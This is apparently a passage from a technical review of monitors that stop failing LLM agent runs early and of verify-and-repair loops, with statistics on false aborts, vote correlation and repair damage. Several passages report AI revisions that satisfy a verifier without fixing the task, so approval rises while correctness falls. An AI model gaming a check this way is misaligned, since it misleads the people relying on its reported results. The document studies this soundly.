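With fewer than the minimum number of successful runs, E-valuator sets the threshold at infinity and never stops a run. The table gives this minimum at 95% confidence and the number of runs an agent would need on average to produce that many successes.

| Limit on false aborts | Successful runs needed | Total runs if half succeed | Total runs if a fifth succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
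| 10% | 29 | 58 | 145 |
| 5% | 59 | 118 | 295 |
| 2% | 149 | 298 | 745 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 1,495 |

E-valuator needs further runs to estimate the ratios. Sadhuka and colleagues used half of their calibration data for that, and doing the same would double the totals. They also included the chance of a bad threshold in the overall limit, so for a limit of 5% they would set *α* at 4.5% and *δ* at 0.5%, which requires 116 successful runs instead of 59.

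Liang and colleagues did not allow for a small sample in this way when they set StopLoss's threshold. The threshold stopped four of their 90 successful runs, which by the same binomial reasoning supports a limit of only about 10% on the false-abort rate at 95% confidence. To support a 5% limit, it would have had to stop none of them.

Schirmer and colleagues also describe a weaker guarantee that needs less data. It limits the average false abort rate over all the calibration samples a developer might have drawn, so the rate for any one developer's threshold may exceed the limit. For a 5% limit, 19 successful runs are enough. *Doomed from the Start* tested a similar average-based threshold that was meant to keep 95% of good runs at a single check. With two of its three models, the threshold kept only 93.3% and 94.0% on average.

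### E-valuator's results

Sadhuka and colleagues tested E-valuator on three math datasets (GSM8k, MATH and AIME) and three other question-answering datasets (HotpotQA, MedQA and MMLU-Pro). The runs came from two tool-using agents and from Claude Sonnet 4 reasoning step by step. Each test used 20% of the runs for calibration and the rest for evaluation, and was repeated over 50 random splits. E-valuator's false abort rate stayed within the limit on all six datasets.

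Other methods broke the limit or caught fewer failures. These are the results on HotpotQA with a limit of 40%:

| Method | Good runs stopped | Failing runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Stop when the verifier's raw score falls below 0.4 | 60% | 84% |
| A variant of the 1/*α* threshold on the estimated ratio | 41% | 84% |
| Threshold from successful runs, raw scores | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

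The last two methods set their thresholds the same way, so the difference between them comes from the ratio, which combines all the scores so far. In theory, the true ratio grows faster on average on failing runs than any other statistic to which Ville's inequality applies.

Recalibrating the verifier's scores to match real success rates does not limit false aborts either. Sadhuka and colleagues give an example in which a verifier assigns a 0.5% chance of success to 99% of runs and a 50% chance to the other 1%, and both figures are accurate. In 100,000 runs, the first group contains 495 successes and the second 500. A rule that stops only runs with a chance below 1% therefore stops about half of the runs that would have succeeded.

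The savings were modest. On MATH, E-valuator cut token use by 16%, but accuracy fell from 57% to 49%, so tokens per correct answer fell by only about 2%, not counting the verifier's compute. The best tradeoff in the paper kept 90% of the original accuracy with 80% of the tokens, which lowers tokens per correct answer by about 11%. The verifiers were weak, with average AUROCs of 0.59–0.70, and a better one should catch more failures under the same limit on false aborts. These tasks are also much shorter than typical coding runs.

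A simpler method, a single threshold on the verifier's raw score set from calibration data, may do about as well as E-valuator. Schirmer and colleagues found that, on math problems and harmful conversations, the threshold caught roughly as many bad outputs and raised its alarms earlier. Sadhuka and colleagues had found instead that E-valuator caught more failures and stopped them sooner.

The two studies used different math verifiers and measured speed differently. Schirmer and colleagues averaged speed only over the failures each method caught, so a method that also catches some difficult failures late looks slower. A developer with a good verifier could reasonably try the simple threshold first, since it needs no estimated ratios.

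### Reading the model's activations

A monitor can also use the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. *Doomed from the Start* (July 2026) trains simple classifiers called probes to predict failure from the activations at the end of each action. The system checks a run after each of its first six rounds, using a separate probe and threshold for each round. A run continues only if it passes each check, an arrangement the paper calls a cascade.

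The developer sets one target for the whole run, such as 90% of good runs surviving all six checks. A search then divides the permitted losses among the rounds. An early check can save more tokens, but the probe may not yet be reliable. For each round, the search tries six minimum pass rates for good runs, from 85% to 100%, for 6⁶ (46,656) combinations in total. It sets the thresholds for each combination on one group of tasks and simulates the result on a second group. Among the combinations that exceed the target by at least two percentage points, it selects the one that saves the most tokens.

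The two-point margin is needed because the best of 46,656 combinations probably did well partly by luck. The margin reduces the risk of missing the target but does not eliminate it. In one experiment with 20 random splits of the tasks, up to 12 of the chosen cascades fell below the target without the margin, and up to four did with it.

To get a guarantee, the developer freezes the chosen cascade and tests it once on fresh runs. The number of combinations tried no longer matters, because these runs had no influence on the choice. As the earlier table shows, certifying that 98% of good runs survive requires at least 149 fresh successes, and certifying 99% requires at least 299. With the 114 successes in one of the paper's examples, the developer could certify at most 97.4%.

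These minimums assume that the cascade stops none of the fresh successes. A cascade with a true false-abort rate of 3% meets a 5% limit, but it has only about a 17% chance of getting through 59 successes without a false abort. A developer needs a much larger sample to have a good chance of passing the test.

*Doomed from the Start* tested three small models on TextCraft, a text-based crafting game, and WebShop, a simulated online shop, with 800 runs for each combination of model and environment.

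| Environment and model | Tokens saved, 90% target | Best single check, 90% target | Tokens saved, 95% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft, Qwen-2.5-7B | 60.2% | 40.1% | 45.0% |
| TextCraft, Qwen3-1.7B | 47.3% | 29.9% | 26.8% |
| TextCraft, Llama-3.2-3B | 34.7% | 22.0% | 17.2% |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B | 54.9% | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| WebShop, Qwen-2.5-7B | 35.9% | 19.2% | 20.6% |
| WebShop, Llama-3.2-3B | 24.7% | 2.8% | 13.6% |

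The cascades in the table used the two-point margin, not the certificate. The average share of good runs that survived was within 2.4 percentage points of the target in every setting.

Activations were more informative than behavior. With Qwen3-1.7B on WebShop and a 95% target, probes on activations saved 41.6% of tokens, while a monitor that used only signals such as error messages and the model's token probabilities saved 9.9%. But developers can read activations only if they run the model themselves or use a service that exposes them, which rules out most closed models. All three models are also far smaller than those in current coding agents.

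The cascade rarely stopped runs when successes were scarce. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, Qwen3-1.7B succeeded in only 106 of 477 runs, and the cascade saved 2–4% of tokens. This errs on the side of caution, but it makes the method least useful for agents that waste the most computing on failed runs.

### When new runs differ from the calibration runs

All these guarantees assume that the old and new runs are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) lists two common ways for this assumption to fail, hand-picked calibration tasks and updates to the agent after calibration. StopLoss failed when its tasks changed, and its false-abort rate on SWE-Bench Pro was far above even the 10% limit that its calibration sample could support.

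*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, argues that such assumptions are hard to maintain for agents because each step depends on earlier ones. This is a serious problem for methods that treat steps as separate samples. E-valuator's threshold and the cascade's certificate treat each run as a single sample, so the steps within a run can depend on one another in any way.

The sample-size formula treats successful runs as independent, but *Doomed from the Start* ran each TextCraft task eight times. A sample of 149 successes from only 20 tasks would provide less information about new tasks than 149 successes from 149 different tasks.

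Cao (2026), in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, measured how an early-stopping predictor performs when the agent changes but the benchmark doesn't. The predictor had the same design as EarlyEval, which stops benchmark runs once their result looks certain. For each of ten models on SWE-bench Verified, Cao trained the predictor on the other nine and required 95% confidence before stopping a run.

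When the predictor stopped a run as a failure, its average confidence was 96%, but only 85% of those runs failed. Of the 52 wrong stops, 25 were of runs by Gemini 3 Pro, whose test runs had all succeeded, so any stop was wrong. Without that model, about 8% of the stops were wrong, still twice the rate implied by the predictor's confidence.

After Cao corrected for each model's success rate, most of the remaining error was small, but the predictor stayed about 11 percentage points too confident for Claude Opus 4.6 under every control. This suggests that developers should test a monitor on each new agent. These figures concern the share of stops that were wrong, not the share of good runs that were stopped.

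The verifier can change too, for example when a provider updates the model behind a judge. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes having the current judge regularly rescore a fixed set of human-labeled examples. The examples and labels stay the same, so a change in the gap between the scores and the labels must come from the judge.

The usual remedy for any of these changes is to recalibrate on fresh runs. But once a monitor is in use, it stops some runs before their outcomes are known, so the developer has to let a random sample of runs finish regardless of alarms. Recalibration also delays the point at which the monitor breaks even. If calibration costs as much as 800 full runs and the monitor saves 20% of the cost of each later run, recovering the cost of calibration takes 4,000 later runs. An agent that changes every few weeks may never complete that many runs between updates.

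### What a bound on false aborts leaves out

The bound applies to the average over tasks, so a monitor can meet it and still stop many good runs on hard tasks. Suppose 90% of an agent's successes come from easy tasks and 10% from hard ones. A monitor that stops 1% of the good runs on easy tasks and 41% of those on hard tasks has an overall false abort rate of 5%, which satisfies a 5% limit.

This pattern is plausible because many monitors predict failure largely by recognizing hard tasks. On MATH, many of E-valuator's stops came after the first action, when there was little evidence of how the run was going. A developer can set a separate limit for hard tasks, but each group needs its own 59 successes for a 5% rule, and hard tasks produce the fewest successes. The bound also counts every run the grader passed as a success, so any errors in the grader's labels carry over to the bound.

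A limit on false aborts also doesn't guarantee that the monitor catches any failures, because a monitor that never stops a run meets every such limit. The developer can instead limit missed failures by using failing runs to set the threshold, as Schirmer and colleagues did. With Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the math problems, a low limit on missed failures led to many false alarms. A single threshold can meet strict limits on both errors only if the verifier separates successful runs from failing ones well.

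*Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents the newest method, LeBet, which has bounds on both false aborts and missed failures. LeBet learns readable rules, such as "the agent repeated an earlier action and the tool call failed". At each step, the evidence grows if a rule applies and shrinks if none does, and the monitor stops the run when the evidence reaches 1/*α*. Because LeBet learns and calibrates the rules on the same runs, its bounds require that removing one run would barely change the learned monitor. They also require exchangeability among successful runs and among failing runs. The bound on missed failures is useful only if the rules apply much more often in failing runs.

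With the small model Ministral 3 8B on SWE-bench Lite, LeBet saved 34.5% of tokens and stopped 13.6% of the good runs. The published percentages fit a test of 120 runs in which it stopped 3 of 22 good runs and 29 of 98 failing ones. If those are the counts, the underlying false abort rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 35%.

Even if a valid limit keeps a monitor from stopping more than 5% of the runs that would succeed, most of its stops can be false aborts. Suppose 90 of an agent's 100 runs would succeed, and the monitor stops 5% of those and 30% of the other 10. On average, it stops 4.5 runs that would have succeeded and 3 that would have failed, so 60% of its stops are false aborts. An agent that succeeds more often needs a stricter limit to keep that percentage the same.

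The limit also doesn't show whether stopping is the right decision, which depends on what the harness does next. Jain and Vedam built a test for this that compares the chance of success from continuing with the chance from restarting. It selects one option only if the data rule out the other being better, after correcting for the number of comparisons. They applied it to 130 recorded runs at six possible restart points, and it was inconclusive in all 103 resulting comparisons. With five attempts per task, even five successes show only that the true success rate is above about 55%, at 95% confidence.

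## When does another round of checking and repair do harm?

Another round does harm, on average, once the current result is so likely to be right that a revision is more likely to introduce an error than correct one. That threshold probability depends on how well the agent repairs its work, and it ranged from 0% to 95% in one set of experiments. A harness that keeps repairing until a checker approves doesn't account for the threshold, and it can replace a right result with a wrong one that the checker then approves.

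### How a right result becomes a wrong one

In a verify-and-repair loop, a verifier checks the agent's result, and the agent revises it until the verifier accepts it. Each repair overwrites the existing attempt, unlike a restart after an alarm, which begins a new one.

Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, traced one math problem through a loop of checking and repair. The problem was about a service that charges every 10 minutes, and the agent correctly calculated 15 charges and a total of $75. The verifier, a language model, accepted this answer in only four of eight judgments, so the harness sent it back. The revised answer, $40, was wrong, but the verifier accepted it in six of eight judgments and the loop returned it.

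The researchers induced the damage by giving the repairing model an altered copy of the problem, in which the service charges every 17 minutes. But the verifier always received the original problem, so the alteration does not explain its errors. A more accurate verifier would have prevented the failure by accepting the correct answer, $75, or rejecting the incorrect one, $40.

### Where repair stops paying

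Wu and colleagues propose a stopping rule, VRR-Stop, that uses four rates. Two are the verifier's false acceptance and false rejection rates. The other two are the chance that a repair fixes a wrong result (*a*) and the chance that it damages a right one (*b*).

Let *q* be the chance that the current result is right. One more repair adds *(1 − q)a* to that chance by fixing wrong results and subtracts *qb* by damaging right ones, for a total change of

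*(1 − q)a − qb*

Another repair raises expected quality only if *q* is below *a/(a + b)*, and lowers it if *q* is above that boundary. The same trade-off applies to the critic in *The Intervention Paradox*, which helps only an agent that fails often enough. *Looping Is Not Reliability* (Gao, Yang and Yang, 2026) derives the same boundary for code repair.

The harness cannot observe *q* and has to estimate it from the verifier's votes, so the verifier's error rates affect the estimate of *q* but not the boundary.

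Suppose *a* is 0.3 and *b* is 0.1, which puts the boundary at 0.75. Before any check, the result has a 60% chance of being right. The verifier accepts 20% of wrong results and rejects 10% of right ones, and two of its three votes are acceptances. The probability of two acceptances followed by a rejection is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 for a right result and 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032 for a wrong one. (The order of the votes makes no difference.) The chance that the result is right is therefore

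*(0.6 × 0.081) / (0.6 × 0.081 + 0.4 × 0.032) = 0.79*

When 79% of results are already right, another round of repair would do more harm than good. If it fixes 30% of the wrong results and damages 10% of the right ones, it gains 6.3 percentage points and loses 7.9. At these rates, the gain and loss are equal when 75% of results are right, so the loop should stop above that level.

| Acceptances in three votes | Chance that the result is right | Effect of one more repair |
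|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% | +29.9 points |
| 1 | 10% | +26.2 points |
| 2 | 79% | −1.7 points |
| 3 | 99% | −9.7 points |

A harness that required a unanimous vote would order a repair after two acceptances and lose quality on average.

The rule can stop on a bad result. If *a* were only 0.05 and *b* were 0.5, the boundary would be about 9%, and the rule would stop even after two rejections in three votes, when the result has a 10% chance of being right. Another repair by this agent would lower that chance. The harness should then try something else, such as a fresh attempt or a person's review.

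If a harness repairs every result in every round, whatever the verifier's verdict, the share of right results moves toward the boundary from above or below. If each round fixes 30% of wrong results (*a* = 0.3) and breaks 10% of right ones (*b* = 0.1), the boundary is 75%. An agent that starts with 60% right results then rises to 66% after one round and 70% after two, while one that starts at 95% falls to 87% and then 82%. With more rounds, both approach 75%.

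### Rising approval, falling quality

Developers often judge a loop by the share of results the verifier accepts. That share rises and falls with the share of right results if the verifier is better than chance and its error rates stay the same. But the two can move in opposite directions if the error rates change, for example because a revision answers the verifier's objections without solving the task. Suppose 80% of results are right and, as in the worked example, the verifier accepts 90% of right results and 20% of wrong ones. It then accepts 76% of all results. If a round of repair lowers the share of right results to 70% but makes the wrong ones plausible enough that the verifier accepts 60% of them, overall acceptance rises to 81%.

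The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes how, when one model repeatedly revises its output and another scores it, the score can keep rising while the true quality falls. In the altered-problem experiment by Wu and colleagues, a repair made a right answer wrong on 55% of 500 problems. The verifier accepted 24% of those repairs by majority vote.

The total number of approved runs is also misleading because it can only go up. With the rates from the worked example and a loop that ends at the first acceptance from a single vote, the verifier accepts 62 of 100 results on the first check, and 87% of those are right. After one repair it accepts another 18, of which 75% are right, and after a second repair about nine more, of which 70% are right. An approval that follows a rejection therefore deserves less trust than one on the first check, although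 the loop still helps overall in this example because it sends mostly wrong results for repair.

Right answers can also become harder for the verifier to recognize in later rounds. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had models check and revise their own reasoning over several rounds. The share of right answers that the check left alone fell sharply from round to round. The drop is partly due to selection, since the answers that a model easily recognizes as right leave the loop first. A false rejection rate measured on first drafts will therefore underestimate the rate in later rounds.

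### The VRR-Stop experiments

Wu and colleagues tested VRR-Stop on math, coding and tool-use tasks, using small open models that are about two years old. The harness requested eight votes per round and allowed up to five repairs. The team estimated *a* and *b* from at most 300 labeled pairs of results from before and after a repair. They inferred the verifier's error rates from the pattern of repeated votes, without labels.

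The table shows the share of final results that were correct. GSM8K and MATH-500 are sets of math problems, and BFCL tests whether a model calls tools correctly. "Altered" means the repairing model received a falsified copy of the problem.

| Setting | Boundary | No repair | Five forced repairs | VRR-Stop | VRR-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-3B | 95% | 74.0% | 87.5% | 84.5% | 81.0% |
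| GSM8K altered, Qwen2.5-3B | 29% | 70.0% | 11.6% | 72.2% | 74.2% |
| GSM8K altered, Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 87.5% | 7.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| GSM8K altered, Mistral-7B | 2% | 50.7% | 4.7% | 46.3% | 48.7% |
| GSM8K altered, Llama-3-8B | 5% | 80.3% | 5.7% | 22.3% | 79.3% |
| MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 3% | 79.8% | 15.0% | 79.8% | 79.6% |
| BFCL, Qwen2.5-7B | 19% | 81.2% | 37.2% | 78.2% | 81.0% |

The paper's headline result, with Qwen2.5-3B on altered problems, is a gain of 60.6 points (from 11.6% to 72.2%) over a harness that repairs every answer five times, even when the verifier approves of it. Never repairing reached 70.0%, and a loop that stopped when a majority of votes accepted the answer reached 69.0%, so most of the gain comes from avoiding the damage that forced repair does when the repairing model has the wrong problem. VRR-Stop's advantage of 2.2 points over never repairing is within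 the noise (95% interval −0.4 to +4.8).

VRR-Stop did better than no repair in two of the seven settings, the same in two and worse in three. Its largest gain was 10.5 points in the first row, where the repairs were good, but it stopped too early to match five forced repairs.

In the Llama result, the verifier could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones, accepting 39% of the right ones and 36% of the wrong ones. Its false rejection rate was 61%, but the estimate from repeated votes was 8%. VRR-Stop therefore treated each rejection as strong evidence of an error and triggered repairs that made most of the right answers wrong.

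VRR-Guard, the team's fallback for such cases, keeps the earlier answer unless the new one gets at least five more of the eight votes. It doesn't require estimates of the error rates, and even in its worst setting it scored within about two points of doing no repair. However, it achieved only about half of the available gain in the first row. The team chose the five-vote margin after trying nine values on these same seven settings, so its results on new tasks may be somewhat worse.

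A better verifier does not make the repair step safer. In another GSM8K test with an accurate verifier, five forced repairs reduced the share of right answers from 72.7% to 9.7%. Forced repair ignores the verifier's verdicts, but a version of VRR-Stop that used the true error rates also ended at 66.3%, lower than the 72.7% with no repairs.

The boundary also moves during a run. In the first row's setting, the chance of fixing a wrong answer fell from 41.5% in the first round to 3.2% in the fifth, presumably because the easy errors were fixed first. If the damage rate stayed at 2%, the boundary would fall from 95% to about 62%. Rates measured on first repairs therefore overstate how useful later repairs are.

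### Repair without tampering

Ordinary revision does less damage than revision from a falsified problem. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, had 29 open models answer test questions and then reconsider their answers without any new information. Two Llama models each fixed 35.0% of their wrong answers, but one gained from revision and the other lost:

- The 8-billion-parameter model damaged 19.1% of its right answers to grade-school math problems, which puts its boundary at 65%. Only 17.4% of its first answers were right, so revision raised its accuracy by 25.5 points.
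- The 70-billion-parameter model damaged only 5.4% of its right answers to yes-or-no reading questions, for a boundary of 87%. But 89.3% of its first answers were right, so its accuracy fell by 1.1 points.

These figures illustrate the boundary but do not test it, because the rates and the change in accuracy are calculated from the same answers and therefore have to agree. A test would use rates from earlier runs to predict the change in accuracy in later runs. Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 39 of Zhang's 82 pairings of model and task.

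Letting the model decide which answers to revise reduces the damage. In the self-checking loop that Samanta and colleagues tested, the models fixed 10.8% of the initially wrong answers and made 3.9% of the right ones wrong. By the same formula, such a loop raises accuracy only if less than about 73% of the agent's first answers are right. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) reports a more favorable case, in which refinement kept fixing wrong answers over successive rounds and did limited damage to right ones.

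In code repair, whether another round does harm depends largely on what the agent sees before it revises. Gao and colleagues had a small Qwen model revise 30 faulty Python functions three times each, even when the code already worked. When the model saw the test output for its current code, 82.0% of the programs were correct after one revision but only 67.3% after two. Since 84.7% had been correct at some point, the revisions broke many programs that had been working.

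The same team then gave a larger Qwen model programs that were already correct and allowed it to leave them unchanged. The model broke 4 of 135 programs when given current test output, and 34 when given output from an earlier, faulty version of the same program. In one function meant to shift letters by four places, a repair had correctly changed the shift from 12 to 4, but an old error report led the model to change it back. A harness can prevent this by recording which version of the code each test result belongs to and discarding results that don't match the current version.

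An agent can also save each version that passes its tests and return to that version if a later revision fails. Gao and colleagues tried both safeguards together. No initially correct program ended up broken, but the agent repaired fewer of the faulty ones, and the combined policy missed the target the team had set in advance.

Repair is more useful when an accurate outside check triggers it. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, chains of 20 requests that build on one another. On their own, the agents completed 51% of the chains. In a second version of the experiment, if hidden tests failed after a request, the agent learned only that verification had failed and could attempt one repair. Completion rose to 59%, with gains of 1–22 percentage points depending on the model, but the share of chains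 in which a previously passing test broke also rose by 3–9 points.

The agents could not have done that check themselves. When Cuadron and Gupta asked models whether a finished implementation was correct, the models were right 53% of the time. A loop that relied on those reviews would be in much the same position as the one with the Llama verifier.

### Are repeated votes independent?

VRR-Stop compares stopping now with making one more repair, but a harness can also collect more votes. In the worked example, it could collect three more votes and repair only if at most one of them is an accept. That would raise the chance of ending with a correct result from 79% to about 85%, if the new votes are independent of the old ones.

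Repeated checks by the same model usually aren't independent, so a model that overlooks a mistake once will probably overlook it again. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, repeatedly asked the same model judges which of two responses was better. On one dataset, the correlation between a judge's errors on repeated votes was 0.66–0.97. One small judge was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with a majority of five.

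They also give a formula for correlated votes, in which the judge's chance of an error varies from item to item. Applied to the worked example, it changes the meaning of two acceptances in three votes:

| Correlation between votes | Chance that the result is right | Decision at a boundary of 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79% | Stop |
| 0.1 | 73% | Repair |
| 0.7 | 52% | Repair |

Any correlation between votes above about 0.07 reverses the decision. At a correlation of 0.7, two acceptances and one rejection lower the estimated probability that the result is right to below the initial 60%. When votes are strongly correlated, a right result normally gets three acceptances, so a single rejection is evidence that the result is wrong.

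Strong judges also tend to give the same verdict when they judge the same report again. Smyth and colleagues gave a Claude Opus 4.8 judge the same 774 reports eight times each, and all eight verdicts agreed for 705 of them. The judge may have been accurate or may have repeated its errors, but either way the seven extra votes added little. Rerunning a test suite that always gives the same result would add nothing.

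Using different models helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of *φ*, they are worth about

*k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)*

independent votes. The average correlation on the main dataset was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes. The panel was 0.2 points more accurate than its best member on that dataset and less accurate on the other two. By the same formula, eight votes from one judge with a correlation of 0.7 are worth about 1.4.

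Wu and colleagues acknowledge that repeated votes may be correlated. They tried a version of VRR-Stop that allows for differences between items, but it did worse on the altered problems (66.6% against 72.2%) because it overestimated the false acceptance rate and triggered too many repairs. Correcting for correlation requires good estimates, which are hard to get from votes alone. A sample of results with known labels is more reliable because it directly measures how often a two-to-one vote is right.

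VRR-Stop also assumes that a repair is equally likely to damage any correct result. In a real loop, the correct results that go to repair are those the verifier wrongly rejected, and they come with a mistaken explanation of what is wrong. An agent that follows this explanation may damage them more often than average. The team measured *b* by repairing every result, regardless of the votes, so their figures do not isolate this effect.

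### The verifier tax

A loop can also check each action before it takes effect. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 2,970 simulated customer-service runs for an airline and a shop, using two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. The study compared three designs. In the first, the agent acted without checks. In the other two, the same model also served as a planner and as a verifier, which could block an action and tell the agent why. One verifier had only general instructions, and the other also had the company's rules.

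| Model and task | Success, plain agent | Success, general verifier | Success, verifier with rules | Tokens compared with plain agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 25.3% | 23.3% | 2.7–2.8 times |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 20.0% | 21.5% | 2.6 times |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 26.0% | 25.3% | 2.2 times |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 5.5% | 5.5% | 2.0–2.2 times |

The checked designs used 2.0–2.8 times as many tokens, and none of the changes in success is large compared with the variation between repeated runs. Some of the extra tokens came from the planner that both checked designs also added, and the study has no design with a verifier alone. The checks were meant to help with the task and enforce company policy, but most successful runs still broke a rule.

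The team attributes the poor results mainly to the agents' inability to recover after a rejection, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Among the checked runs, 21.3% succeeded when there was no rejection or tool error, compared with 18.7% when there was only a rejection. The gap is small, and harder tasks probably attract more rejections, which could explain part of it. Runs with both a rejection and a tool error did much worse, at 7.7%. The reported success rate of near 0% after GPT-OSS-20B's safety-related rejections in the shop tasks is based on only three cases.

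The agents also rarely had several proposals rejected in a row. In more than 95% of the 2,414 sequences of rejections, the verifier rejected one proposal and accepted the next. Most of these runs still failed, so getting the next proposal accepted did little to help a run succeed.

### Approval after three rejections

If the verifier rejected three proposals in a row, the harness accepted the third by default so that the run could continue. This happened in 28 runs, about 1.4% of those with a verifier, and one of them succeeded. Other runs with a rejection succeeded 18.7% of the time, and at that rate about five of the 28 would have succeeded. Three rejections in a row therefore seem to indicate that a run is more likely to fail, although 28 runs is a small sample.

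In each of these runs, the verifier gave the same reason every time. A higher limit on attempts would probably not have helped, because the agent kept making the same mistake, much as agents elsewhere keep a false belief across retries. Sah and colleagues also recalculated the results as if the harness had ended each of these runs as a failure, which would have lost only one success.

The default did little damage in a simulation, where a wrong refund harms nobody. In real use, it would carry out an action that the verifier had just rejected three times. Claude Code's override of a `Stop` hook that keeps blocking is less risky because it ends the agent's work rather than executing a disputed action. If the rejected action cannot be undone, a harness could refuse it and pass the case to a person. That would have affected fewer than 2% of the checked runs here.

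### Turn limits in the same study

GLM-4-9B had up to 30 turns and GPT-OSS-20B had up to 15, where a turn is one exchange with the customer or a tool. Without a verifier, GLM-4-9B succeeded in 28.7% of its airline runs, but only 17.3% succeeded within 15 turns. A 15-turn limit would therefore have ended about 40% of its successful runs before they succeeded. Another table in the same paper gives 22.0% instead of 17.3%, which would reduce that share to 23%. GPT-OSS-20B reached its final success rate on the airline tasks by turn 10 without a verifier, but took longer in the two designs with one.

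Rejected proposals did not count toward the turn limit, since the agent revised them before it acted. The limit therefore did little to contain token use. GLM-4-9B's airline runs with the general verifier used about 130,000 tokens on average, but the top 5% used 355,000 or more. To contain token use from repeated checking, a developer needs to limit tokens or rejections as well as turns.
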